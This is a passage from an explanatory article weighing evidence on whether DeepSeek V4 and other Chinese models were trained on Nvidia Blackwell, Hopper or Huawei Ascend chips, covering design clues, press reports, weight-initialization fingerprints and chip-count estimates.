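| FP4 features | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No limit on servers per token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FP8 training code written for Nvidia cores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| FP8 weights still scaled in V3's 128 × 128 blocks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0432 | 0.0270 | 0.0005 |
| Final probability | 61% | 38% | 1% |

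The FP4 features are as much evidence for the 910C as for Blackwell. The 910C has no 4-bit circuits, but a developer that trained on it would probably have planned to serve V4 on the Ascend 950, which has them. This is why two groups of observers could support opposite conclusions with similar evidence.

The training code makes the biggest difference. The 910C has no FP8 arithmetic, and a developer training on it would have had little reason to describe a backward pass for Nvidia's cores. The 2% is a guess, but even at 10%, the final probability for the 910C would be only about 4%.

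The last feature favors Hopper, since DeepSeek developed these blocks for V3 and would have needed them less on Blackwell. The evidence is weak, because DeepSeek could have kept the old format on new chips for convenience. But someone who looked only for signs of Blackwell could easily leave it out, and their odds for Blackwell would then be too high even if every other ratio were right.

Together, these clues move the odds of Blackwell to Hopper only from 0.50 to 0.63. With these numbers, V4's design is good evidence that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips but provides almost no information about which generation.

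### Reports from journalists and officials

The starting probabilities exclude two claims made about DeepSeek's chips before V4's release, so that adding those claims here doesn't count them twice.

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Tom's Hardware, the report relied on six unnamed sources. The sources claimed that shell companies set up data centers in Southeast Asia, waited for Nvidia's partners to inspect them, then took them apart and shipped the servers to China.

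Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling far-fetched but said it pursues any tip it receives. The reply was about the alleged smuggling method, so it didn't establish whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling.

In February 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior Trump administration official on the still-unreleased V4. News outlets described the official's claim differently. PC Gamer reported the claim as being that DeepSeek had trained V4 on a cluster of Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. Outlook Business, in *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*, wrote only that DeepSeek "may have" used Blackwell. The first version suggests that the official had specific information, while the second could be no more than a suspicion.

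The official spoke two months before the release, so probably wasn't guessing from V4's published FP4 weights. That makes the claim more useful, because it doesn't just repeat the design evidence. However, neither the official nor The Information's sources gave technical evidence in public. That came only in November 2026, with Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

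The newsletter aiproem notes in *Part 2* that DeepSeek did not disclose whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia or Huawei chips. This silence is weak evidence. A company that had used smuggled chips would have a strong reason to keep quiet, but DeepSeek had not named the training chip for V3.2 either, and most developers disclose little.

To continue the example, suppose each of the two claims is three times as likely if DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Blackwell as if it used Hopper. If the claims are independent, the odds rise from 0.63 to 0.63 × 3 × 3 ≈ 5.6, or a probability of 85%. But the official may have relied on the same sources as the journalists, or on their article. In that case the second claim adds almost no evidence, and the odds rise only to about 1.9, or a probability of 65%. Outsiders cannot tell how much the sources overlap. The ratio of three may also be too high for the first claim,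 because DeepSeek could have used several thousand Blackwell chips for experiments or post-training and pretrained V4 on other chips.

The smuggling report also weakens one of the design clues. Its sources claimed that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to 72-chip GB200 racks because the smaller servers are easier to move in secret. If so, NVLink would have connected DeepSeek's Blackwell chips in groups of eight, like its H800s, and removing the limit on servers per token would make no more sense on Blackwell than on the H800s. If the probability in that row of the table falls from 0.5 to 0.4 for Blackwell, the design evidence leaves the odds of Blackwell to Hopper at 0.50, where they started.

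### V4's post-training on Huawei chips

Reports that Huawei's chips "trained" V4 often don't specify which part of training. According to aiproem, Huawei said its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, but Cunningham points out that Huawei did not specify the stage. The stage matters because most of the time in reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, goes to generating answers, which is similar to serving the model. Huawei's chips could have done a lot of that work without doing any pretraining.

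*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek wanted pretraining, post-training and inference to produce results that match to the last bit. This makes a mix of chips somewhat less likely, because chips from two makers usually add numbers in different orders and round them differently, which would make exact matches difficult. DeepSeek may have had this goal only for its main setup, so Huawei's claim could still be true.

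In June 2026, a different group reported post-training V4-Pro on Huawei chips. The team included Huawei and used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to the Shenzhen city government, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is more demanding than adjusting only a few. Eastmoney lists a Shenzhen research institute, the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and another institute among the participants, and says the work did not include pretraining.

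The team started from weights that DeepSeek had already published, so its choice of chips cannot be evidence of how DeepSeek produced those weights. But the work shows that 910Cs and their software can run a full training step for a model of this size. Memory would not have been an obstacle, since 1,000 of these chips have almost six times the memory needed for V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimizer state.

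Pretraining takes much more compute. Scaling up V3's arithmetic per token to match V4-Pro's greater number of active parameters gives roughly 330 billion operations for each of V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens. Cunningham uses 30% utilization for large Ascend clusters, based on a training run Huawei reported. At that rate, 1,000 910Cs would take about a year and a half to pretrain V4-Pro, and they would have to exchange data reliably throughout. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) described the Shenzhen project as progress for Huawei but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

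In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham estimates that this many Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's serving and much of its post-training, but stresses that this does not show that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them.

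### When the model shapes the chip

Developers can influence chip design, but the reasoning so far has assumed that the developer adapted its model to an existing chip. In October 2026, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) described the relationship as reportedly closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer.

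EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* (2026) adds details from The Information's report. Huawei's engineers worked at DeepSeek's offices and used its technical requirements to improve their designs, focusing on arithmetic, data transfers between chips and training efficiency. Outsiders use these same properties to match a model to a chip.

DeepSeek has confirmed part of this cooperation. In a statement on September 30, reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), it said the two companies had jointly developed a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips and optimized its computation and communication. On the same day, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries, including DeepEP, which handles expert traffic. Shan and Patel see the relationship as a trade, since Huawei lacks a leading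 AI developer to prove that its chips work and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs.

As a result, a future Ascend chip might suit V4 very well even if DeepSeek never used an Ascend chip to pretrain it. For example, Huawei's engineers could follow the advice in *DeepSeek-V4* on how much link speed a chip needs for its arithmetic rate. An outsider could mistake the resulting match for a sign that DeepSeek had designed V4 for the new chip. If Huawei did use V4 as a guide, the probability of a good fit might be 90% if DeepSeek trained on Ascend and 80% if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1.

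Dates can help show whether the model or the hardware was designed first. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had chosen V3.1's scale format for upcoming Chinese chips, and a month later Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 would support formats with such scales. Chips take years to design, so DeepSeek probably adapted its model to a chip that was already planned, rather than Huawei adding this support because of V3.1. But DeepSeek helped develop the 128-chip system, and the companies announced it after V4 had come out. If the system suits V4 well, the model may have influenced its design.

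DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to a November 2026 report in the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources. Eastmoney specifies that the plan is for pretraining, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip. According to EconoTimes, DeepSeek intended to begin training models on the 950DT by the end of 2026 while still looking for ways to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

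These reports rely on unnamed sources and describe plans that could change. The chip supply is also uncertain. EconoTimes reports that Huawei would deliver most of its Ascend 960DT chips to DeepSeek starting in early 2027, but Huawei's public schedule from September 2025 listed the 960 for late 2027.

The V5 plan is nevertheless modest evidence that DeepSeek did not pretrain V4 on Ascend. STAR Market Daily's sources said DeepSeek had previously used Ascend mainly for inference, and Eastmoney's article presents V5 as the first leading Chinese model that would be pretrained on Chinese chips. That overlooks LongCat, but it would be a strange description if DeepSeek had already pretrained V4 on Huawei's chips.

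If DeepSeek releases V5, a design that suits Huawei's Ascend 950 will be weak evidence that it was trained on Ascend chips, because the two companies have been adapting their products to each other. Pretraining in Huawei's own HiF8 format would be much stronger evidence. But DeepSeek has preferred formats that work on many chips, so it might well avoid HiF8 even if it trains V5 entirely on Ascend.

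## Checking the answer against traces left in the weights

V4's design fits both Hopper and Blackwell chips, but its published weights contain a more direct clue. According to the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), it was hard in April 2025 to determine with certainty from a finished model what hardware had trained it, which made export controls harder to enforce. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue of Unemployment Labs, formerly of OpenAI, published a method that partly solves this problem.

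Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random values, a step called initialization. DePue's method recovers traces of those values to infer how many processor cores the chip that generated them had. This number differs between Hopper and Blackwell chips.

### How the core count affects the weights

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence under the same conditions. Filling a large table of weights can take hundreds of millions of these numbers, so a GPU divides the work among many parallel threads. Each thread has its own sequence, which depends on the seed and on the thread's position in the group.

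Suppose a chip has to fill 12 weights using four threads, A, B, C and D. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers, so thread A produces A1, A2, A3 and so on. Each thread fills one position, and then all four move to the next free positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |
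| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |

Both rows contain mostly the same numbers, but only the first three positions match. Someone who knew the seed could calculate every thread's sequence and tell from the arrangement how many threads were used.

PyTorch follows this pattern, using code in *DistributionTemplates.h* to place the numbers. If there are T threads, and positions, threads and numbers are all counted from zero, then position p receives number ⌊p/T⌋ from thread (p mod T). The rule holds even though each thread generates four numbers at a time, because the thread places them T positions apart.

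The thread count depends on the chip. PyTorch groups threads into blocks of 256 and gives each core as many blocks as the core can run at once (*rng_prims.py*). These chips can run 2,048 threads per core, or eight blocks. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) lists the resulting thread totals. The last column below shows where the first thread's second number would fall in a table with 4,096 weights per row.

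| Chips | Cores | Threads | Row where the first thread's second number lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 67 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 75 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 77 |

Two layouts match only until the smaller group of threads has finished its first pass. In a table of 500 million weights, a Hopper chip and a B200 with the same seed would produce the same values in only the first 270,336 positions, about 0.05% of the table. A table with fewer than 270,336 weights has the same layout on all of these chips, so only larger tables can be used to identify the hardware.

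The thread count also affects tables that PyTorch fills later. After each table, PyTorch moves a counter forward so that the next table gets fresh random numbers. A table of 100 million weights, by the formula in *rng_prims.py*, moves the counter by 372 on a chip with 132 cores, 332 on one with 148 and 324 on one with 152. The next table can therefore differ between these chips from the first weight onward.

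### Why starting values survive training

Training changes most weights but leaves some almost unchanged. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up only the rows for tokens that appear in the text. Developers usually reserve some tokens for later use. If a reserved token never appears during training, its row receives no corrections and can keep its starting values almost exactly.

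The rest of the weights keep what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. A trained weight is its starting value plus the changes made during training. The changes may be much larger than the starting value, but they rarely cancel it completely.

A relationship too weak to see in any single weight can be obvious across a million of them. Suppose a million trained weights have a correlation of 0.02 with their starting values. The correlation across a million pairs of unrelated numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, so 0.02 is 20 times the usual random variation, or 20 sigma.

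### Searching for the seed and the thread count

The published files don't list the seed or the thread count, so DePue searched for both. For each combination, a computer calculated the starting weights it would have produced and compared them with the published ones. Other computers can run the same formula, so the search doesn't require the original chip. DePue then tested the best combination, unchanged, on weights not used in the search.

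A search this large will find some good matches by luck. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations and expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma. A standard approximation for the largest of N random results, √(2 ln N), gives 7.7. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that match Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The weakest individual test DePue reports reaches 20 sigma.

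Luck could not plausibly produce even a 20-sigma score. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, a single try has roughly a 1 in 10^88 chance of scoring that high, so a chance result remains extremely unlikely even after 6 trillion tries. The method can also easily distinguish 148 cores from 152, because the right seed with the wrong thread count puts almost every number in the wrong place. High sigma values rule out coincidence, but they don't rule out a different kind of chip that produces the same layout.

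### Tests on known models and physical chips

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched every disclosure. The method also indicated 152 cores for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, and Nvidia reports using GB200s for one phase of that model's training in its technical report.

The difficulty of this test depends on the mix of hardware. If nearly all 24 developers had used Hopper, always guessing "Hopper" would have scored almost as well. The physical tests are more convincing because they compare exact numbers.

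*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026), from the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 to try to regenerate 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of these, 461 had a correlation above 0.99 with the published weights, and 445 matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had kept their starting values.

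The 445 exact matches would be hard to explain unless DePue had found the right seed and layout, because each row contains thousands of numbers and a different thread count would have produced different ones.

### Could AMD chips have left the same trace?

The only alternative DePue identified is AMD's MI300X. It has 304 processing units, but an operator can configure it to use only 148 or 152 of them. DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts as the Blackwell chips.

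To tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips, DePue compared small differences in how they carry out one of the calculations. Owen reports that the two would give different answers for 377 values in V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's answer in 363 of them and AMD's in none, which rules out AMD for V4-Flash. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

The same test could not settle the question for the other five models. Reproducing Kimi K3's rows on a GB200 doesn't settle it either, because a suitably configured MI300X should produce nearly the same rows. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for these models, since a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way and leave about half of each chip's processing units unused. A setting of 152 units is slightly less strange than 148 because it is exactly half of the chip's units,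 but a developer short of computing power would have little reason to choose either.

The distinction matters less for export policy, because a developer that had used the MI300X would still have had access to a chip restricted from export to China.

### Results by developer

All four developers with Blackwell readings had earlier models that matched Hopper.

| Developer | Latest earlier model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Cores |
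|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six Blackwell readings may come from only five pretraining runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so Unemployment Labs suggests it may be K3 with further post-training.

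The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. DePue takes this as a sign that these companies have not switched to Blackwell, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a model made by training an older one further inherits the older model's trace. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, began with V3's weights, so its main weights would still match Hopper even if DeepSeek had done all the additional training on other chips.

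Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, posted six weeks before K3, has Hopper-era weights except for a small part that matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably initialized that part separately, when it already had access to newer chips. Without that part, the model would have matched only Hopper chips.

The published weights of Meituan's LongCat 2.0 contain no Nvidia trace, which fits the company's statement that it trained the model on Chinese chips. This is weak evidence, though, because a developer that trained on Nvidia chips could also leave no trace if it initialized the weights on a CPU or wrote its own initialization software.

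Developers can easily avoid leaving a readable trace in future models. They could also plant a false one, because any computer can calculate the Hopper layout. Few had a reason to do this before DePue published the method, so readings from models released before November 2026 are more trustworthy than readings from later models.

The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, because all three have 132 cores. V3's trace is consistent with DeepSeek's account that it used H800s, but it would look the same if DeepSeek had secretly used H100s. The trace therefore can't settle the dispute over V3, even though the difference between the chips matters under the export rules.

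### Did the same chips train the model?

The trace identifies the chip that initialized the weights, but a developer could have trained the model on a different chip. This is the main gap between DePue's evidence and the claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell.

Initialization and training usually happen on the same hardware, because a training program normally initializes the weights when it starts. A developer that moved to a different cluster before training could generate new weights there, since initialization is quick and the random values aren't worth keeping. A move partway through training is more plausible. For example, DeepSeek could have started V4 on rented Blackwell chips, lost access to them and finished on its H800s.

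The 24 models with disclosed hardware are also evidence on this question, because the disclosures are mostly about training. If developers often initialized on one generation of chips and trained on another, some of the 24 readings should have disagreed with the disclosures, but none did. If the two generations differed in 12% of cases, the chance of 24 agreements in a row would be only about 5%. However, many of these developers may have had just one generation of chips at the time, and a company switching between generations has more opportunity to mix them.

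Suppose, again with invented probabilities, that a Blackwell trace has a 90% chance of appearing if DeepSeek did most of V4's pretraining on Blackwell, and a 5% chance if it mostly used Hopper. The likelihood ratio is 18, so finding the trace would raise the odds of Blackwell to Hopper from 0.63, the estimate from the design clues, to 0.63 × 18 ≈ 11, or a probability of about 92%. If the chance of the trace appearing under Hopper were 20% instead of 5%, the probability would be 74%.

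V4-Flash and V4-Pro both match Blackwell, but the two matches aren't independent evidence, so multiplying by 18 twice would overstate their weight. If DeepSeek had a habit of initializing on new chips and training on old ones, it would probably have done so for both models. DePue's estimate that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips also assumes that each developer trained its model on the hardware used to initialize it.

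### Kimi K3 and the eight-chip servers

US officials had made claims about Kimi K3's hardware months before DePue's report. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that, according to the US government, Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) adds that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

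K3's trace supports the claim that Moonshot had access to Blackwell, independently of the officials' sources. But it seems to conflict with accounts that Moonshot trained K3 on linked eight-chip Blackwell servers. Those servers contain B200s or B300s, which have 148 cores. K3's trace shows 152, which a B200 running standard PyTorch would not produce. The GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores, and Nvidia sells them mainly in racks of 72.

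Moonshot may have both bought eight-chip servers and rented GB200 racks abroad, which would fit the government's description. The newer part of Kimi K2.7-Code matches a B200 or B300, so the company apparently had access to such chips shortly before it released K3. If it had both servers and racks, the simplest explanation is that it pretrained K3 on the racks and used the servers for other work. It could also have initialized K3 on a rack and then trained it on the servers, but moving the run would have taken extra effort for no obvious benefit. The accounts may also be wrong about the type of server.

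The Information's sources claimed that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers. The 148-core count inferred from DeepSeek's V4-Flash fits that claim, but the 152-core count inferred from V4-Pro does not. If both counts are right, DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system, and smuggled eight-chip servers could explain only one of them.

Training V4-Pro on 72-chip racks would also help explain why DeepSeek dropped V3's limit on how many servers each token can be sent to. But DeepSeek dropped the limit in V4-Flash too, so the type of rack is unlikely to be the whole reason.

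### Location, ownership and the law

The weights don't show where the training chips were or who owned them. Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, and no such licence has been reported, so Chinese developers probably did not import them legally. But they can legally use these chips in other countries. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by China Money Network, says US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A customer in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the export rules.

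This makes the trace weak evidence for smuggling. In February 2026, a US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* quotes the former White House official Saif Khan responding to the allegation by citing Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells". DePue's findings support the official's claim about the type of chip but not Khan's claim about smuggling, since a rented GB200 in Thailand and a smuggled one in China would initialize the weights identically.

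### How others received the findings

Some early coverage went further than the evidence. Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained on banned Blackwell GPUs, but the traces come from initialization, and training on the same hardware is a further inference. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* described the patterns as consistent only with Blackwell, although it also mentions the AMD alternative. Unemployment Labs partly invited this reading by calling the six models "Blackwell-trained" in its list of main findings, but its summary says the evidence supports that conclusion without proving it.

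Jones (2026) was more careful in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, noting that PyTorch's documentation does not promise identical random numbers across software versions and platforms, even with the same seed, so anyone repeating the tests needs to know the exact settings. This is a good reason to specify the software but not much of an objection to the findings, because a difference in software would normally make a true match fail and would be very unlikely to make hundreds of rows match by accident.

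DePue published code and selected rows of weights so that others could repeat some of the comparisons. According to Jones, the scripts cover DeepSeek-V3 and four other models, so they can check at most four of the six Blackwell readings. The weights are public, so anyone who implements the full search can test the other readings. SecurityLab reported that, as of 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. None of the four developers appears to have replied publicly in the days after the report.

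A reply from a developer could settle more than a replication would, because other researchers can confirm the seed and the core count, but only the records of the developer or its cloud provider can show which chips were used for the rest of the training.

### Identifying chips from a model's outputs

Starting weights contain no information about the chips that now run a model for its users, but rounding differences in the model's outputs can provide evidence about those chips.

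Chips round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 both times and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then rounds 1.008 up to 1.01. Different chips often add long lists of numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Occasionally the change is large enough to alter the text.

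Zhang, Foerster and colleagues tested this idea in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024). With full access to a model, they could distinguish between GPUs with 84% to 100% accuracy. When they could see only its answers, their accuracy was at best about three times that of random guessing. DePue's test for AMD chips similarly looks for small numerical differences between two makers' hardware.

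An outsider can use this approach on closed models, unlike DePue's method, which needs the weights. But software versions, number formats and the number of users a chip serves at once can also change the rounding, and an outsider usually has to guess these settings. A company can move its service to different chips at any time, too. If DeepSeek's answers showed the rounding of Huawei chips, that would identify the chips serving users that day, but DeepSeek could still have pretrained the model entirely on Nvidia hardware.

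## Estimating the size of the training run

An outsider who has a likely chip type can estimate how many of those chips a training run needed. This takes two short formulas. The first estimates the total arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The second divides that total by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = training compute / (peak rate × utilization × time)

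Developers of open-weight models often publish both inputs to the first formula. The second is harder to use because few of them disclose utilization or training time.

### Where the 6 comes from

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four more. Two calculate how the layer's inputs affected the error, so that the chip can pass the correction back to the previous layer. The other two calculate how the weight should change.

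Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the group's database of models, uses the same ratio. For mixture-of-experts models, it counts only the experts that process a given token. Using V3's 671 billion total parameters instead of its 37 billion active ones would make the result 18 times too high and imply a cluster of about 37,000 chips instead of 2,048.

Epoch AI also counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 operation, so the number format affects only the second formula, through the peak rate.

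The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, because that arithmetic doesn't involve weights. For V3, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion, operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues report about 250 billion, 13% more, for texts of 4,096 tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B the gap is under 1%, since that model does far more arithmetic with its weights. The omitted arithmetic grows with the length of the text, so on texts 32 times as long, V3 would need about 900 billion operations per token for it, four times the formula's estimate.

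The estimate also leaves out post-training, which hardly matters for V3. DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure, at $2 per chip-hour, implies 2.8 million chip-hours, of which pretraining took 2.664 million. That leaves about 5% for everything else. Post-training's share is probably larger for V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

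Runs also crash, and engineers have to restart them from an earlier point. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training 5,227 popular open models, multiplies the calculated training time by a factor of at least one to cover restarts, debugging and warm-up. Whole runs that a developer abandons are a separate matter, because the size of the finished model doesn't reflect them.

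### Checking the formulas on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Dividing this compute by 2.664 million H800-hours gives 343 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H800's BF16 peak. Including attention raises the rate to the 385 TFLOP/s used in earlier sections, or 39% of peak. On 2,048 chips, the run would have taken 54 days.

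This calculation uses the disclosed chip-hours to find the utilization, so it doesn't show how well an outsider could have predicted the chip-hours. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–50%. At the H800's BF16 peak, that implies between 1.8 and 3.1 million chip-hours for V3, a range that includes the disclosed figure.

An outsider who knew that DeepSeek had trained in FP8 might have used the FP8 peak instead, which is twice as high. The prediction would then have been 0.9 to 1.5 million chip-hours, too low by a factor of about two or three. V3's training run reached only 17% of the FP8 peak, partly because of the cores reserved for communication and the workaround for Hopper's imprecise FP8 sums. For a similar run, applying the usual 30–50% utilization to the BF16 peak is safer.

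### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four kinds of chip

For V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as for V3. The table shows how many chips could do this in 75 days at 35% of their BF16 peak.

| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,900 |
| H100, H200 or H800 | 989 | 4,300 |
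| Ascend 910C | 752 | 5,700 |

Any of these clusters is a plausible size for a large developer, so the amount of computation doesn't identify the chip. DeepSeek may not even have needed new chips. At V3's utilization, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have trained V4-Pro in about 158 days and V4-Flash in another 41. That would have occupied the cluster for about six and a half of the 16 months between the V3 and V4 releases, which would have been slow and inconvenient but possible. The case for Blackwell therefore depends on the traces of initialization in the weights.

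### The November 2026 estimates

Unemployment Labs used these traces to choose the chip type and then estimated the size of each cluster:

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 10 |
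| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 16 |

DePue used the same two formulas, with 35% utilization and a run of two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). For V4-Pro on GB200s, those inputs give 1,400 to 2,100 chips at the BF16 peak, somewhat fewer than DePue's 2,000 to 2,500.

The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and several ordinary adjustments would account for it. Counting attention, at roughly 330 billion operations per token, raises the estimate to between 1,600 and 2,400 chips. A shorter run of 50 to 65 days would close the gap on its own. Using the FP8 peak can't explain the difference, because it would halve the estimated number of chips.

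DePue also tested the method on V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. At 35% utilization, a run of two to three months would give only 1,200 to 1,800 chips. Reaching DePue's figures takes a run of about 45 to 55 days, and V3's lasted 54. The test therefore supports the assumed utilization, but it doesn't show that anyone can guess the length of a run that a developer has kept private.

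DePue estimated that a Blackwell chip costs about $70,000, based on a Wall Street Journal report about a 36,000-chip installation in Malaysia. At that price, the chips in the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy. Renting them for three months would be much cheaper.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The next table starts from 1,700 GB200s for V4-Pro and changes one input at a time. The ranges for duration and utilization are rough judgements.

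| Input | Range | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 120 days to 45 days | 1,100–2,900 |
| Utilization at BF16 peak | 50% to 20% | 1,200–3,000 |
| Chip type | GB200 to Hopper | 1,700–4,300 |
| Operations per token | 294 billion to 330 billion | 1,700–1,900 |

An unknown chip type adds about as much uncertainty to the estimate as the length of the run or the utilization. An outsider who trusts the inference that the model was trained on Blackwell chips can remove that uncertainty. Most of the rest comes from the length of the run and the utilization, and a technical report that gives exact parameter and token counts doesn't narrow either one.

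Training V4-Pro would take about 750 GB200s if both inputs had their most favorable values, and 5,000 if both had their least favorable, or 5,600 with attention included. That is close to DePue's range of 750 to 6,000. But if the inputs are independent, both are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Assuming each is equally likely to err in either direction, and combining the two errors on a logarithmic scale, gives a narrower range of about 1,000 to 3,800.

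Release dates can limit the estimated length of the run, though usually only loosely. A developer's description of its training software can narrow the estimate of utilization, since some design choices affect it predictably.

### How efficient designs lower the count

A design can reduce the number of chips by needing less arithmetic or by wasting less of each chip's time. Needing less arithmetic usually has the larger effect. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than 11 times as many as V3, mostly because all of its parameters are active for every token. The first formula accounts for this difference if an outsider uses active parameters.

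The utilization figure has to account for savings of the second kind. For example, V3's DualPipe schedule overlaps expert traffic with arithmetic. Without it, utilization would have fallen from 35% to 25%, and DeepSeek would have needed about 2,800 chips to finish in the same 54 days. Someone who assumed that slow links had reduced utilization to 25% would therefore have overestimated the cluster's size by more than a third.

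Saving memory can lower useful utilization. Chips that discard activations in the forward pass have to compute them again in the backward pass. If they recompute everything, they perform eight operations per weight instead of six. The first formula excludes the two extra operations, so a chip that is busy 40% of the time would have a useful utilization of only 30%. DeepSeek mainly recomputed results that took little computation, so its useful utilization fell by much less.

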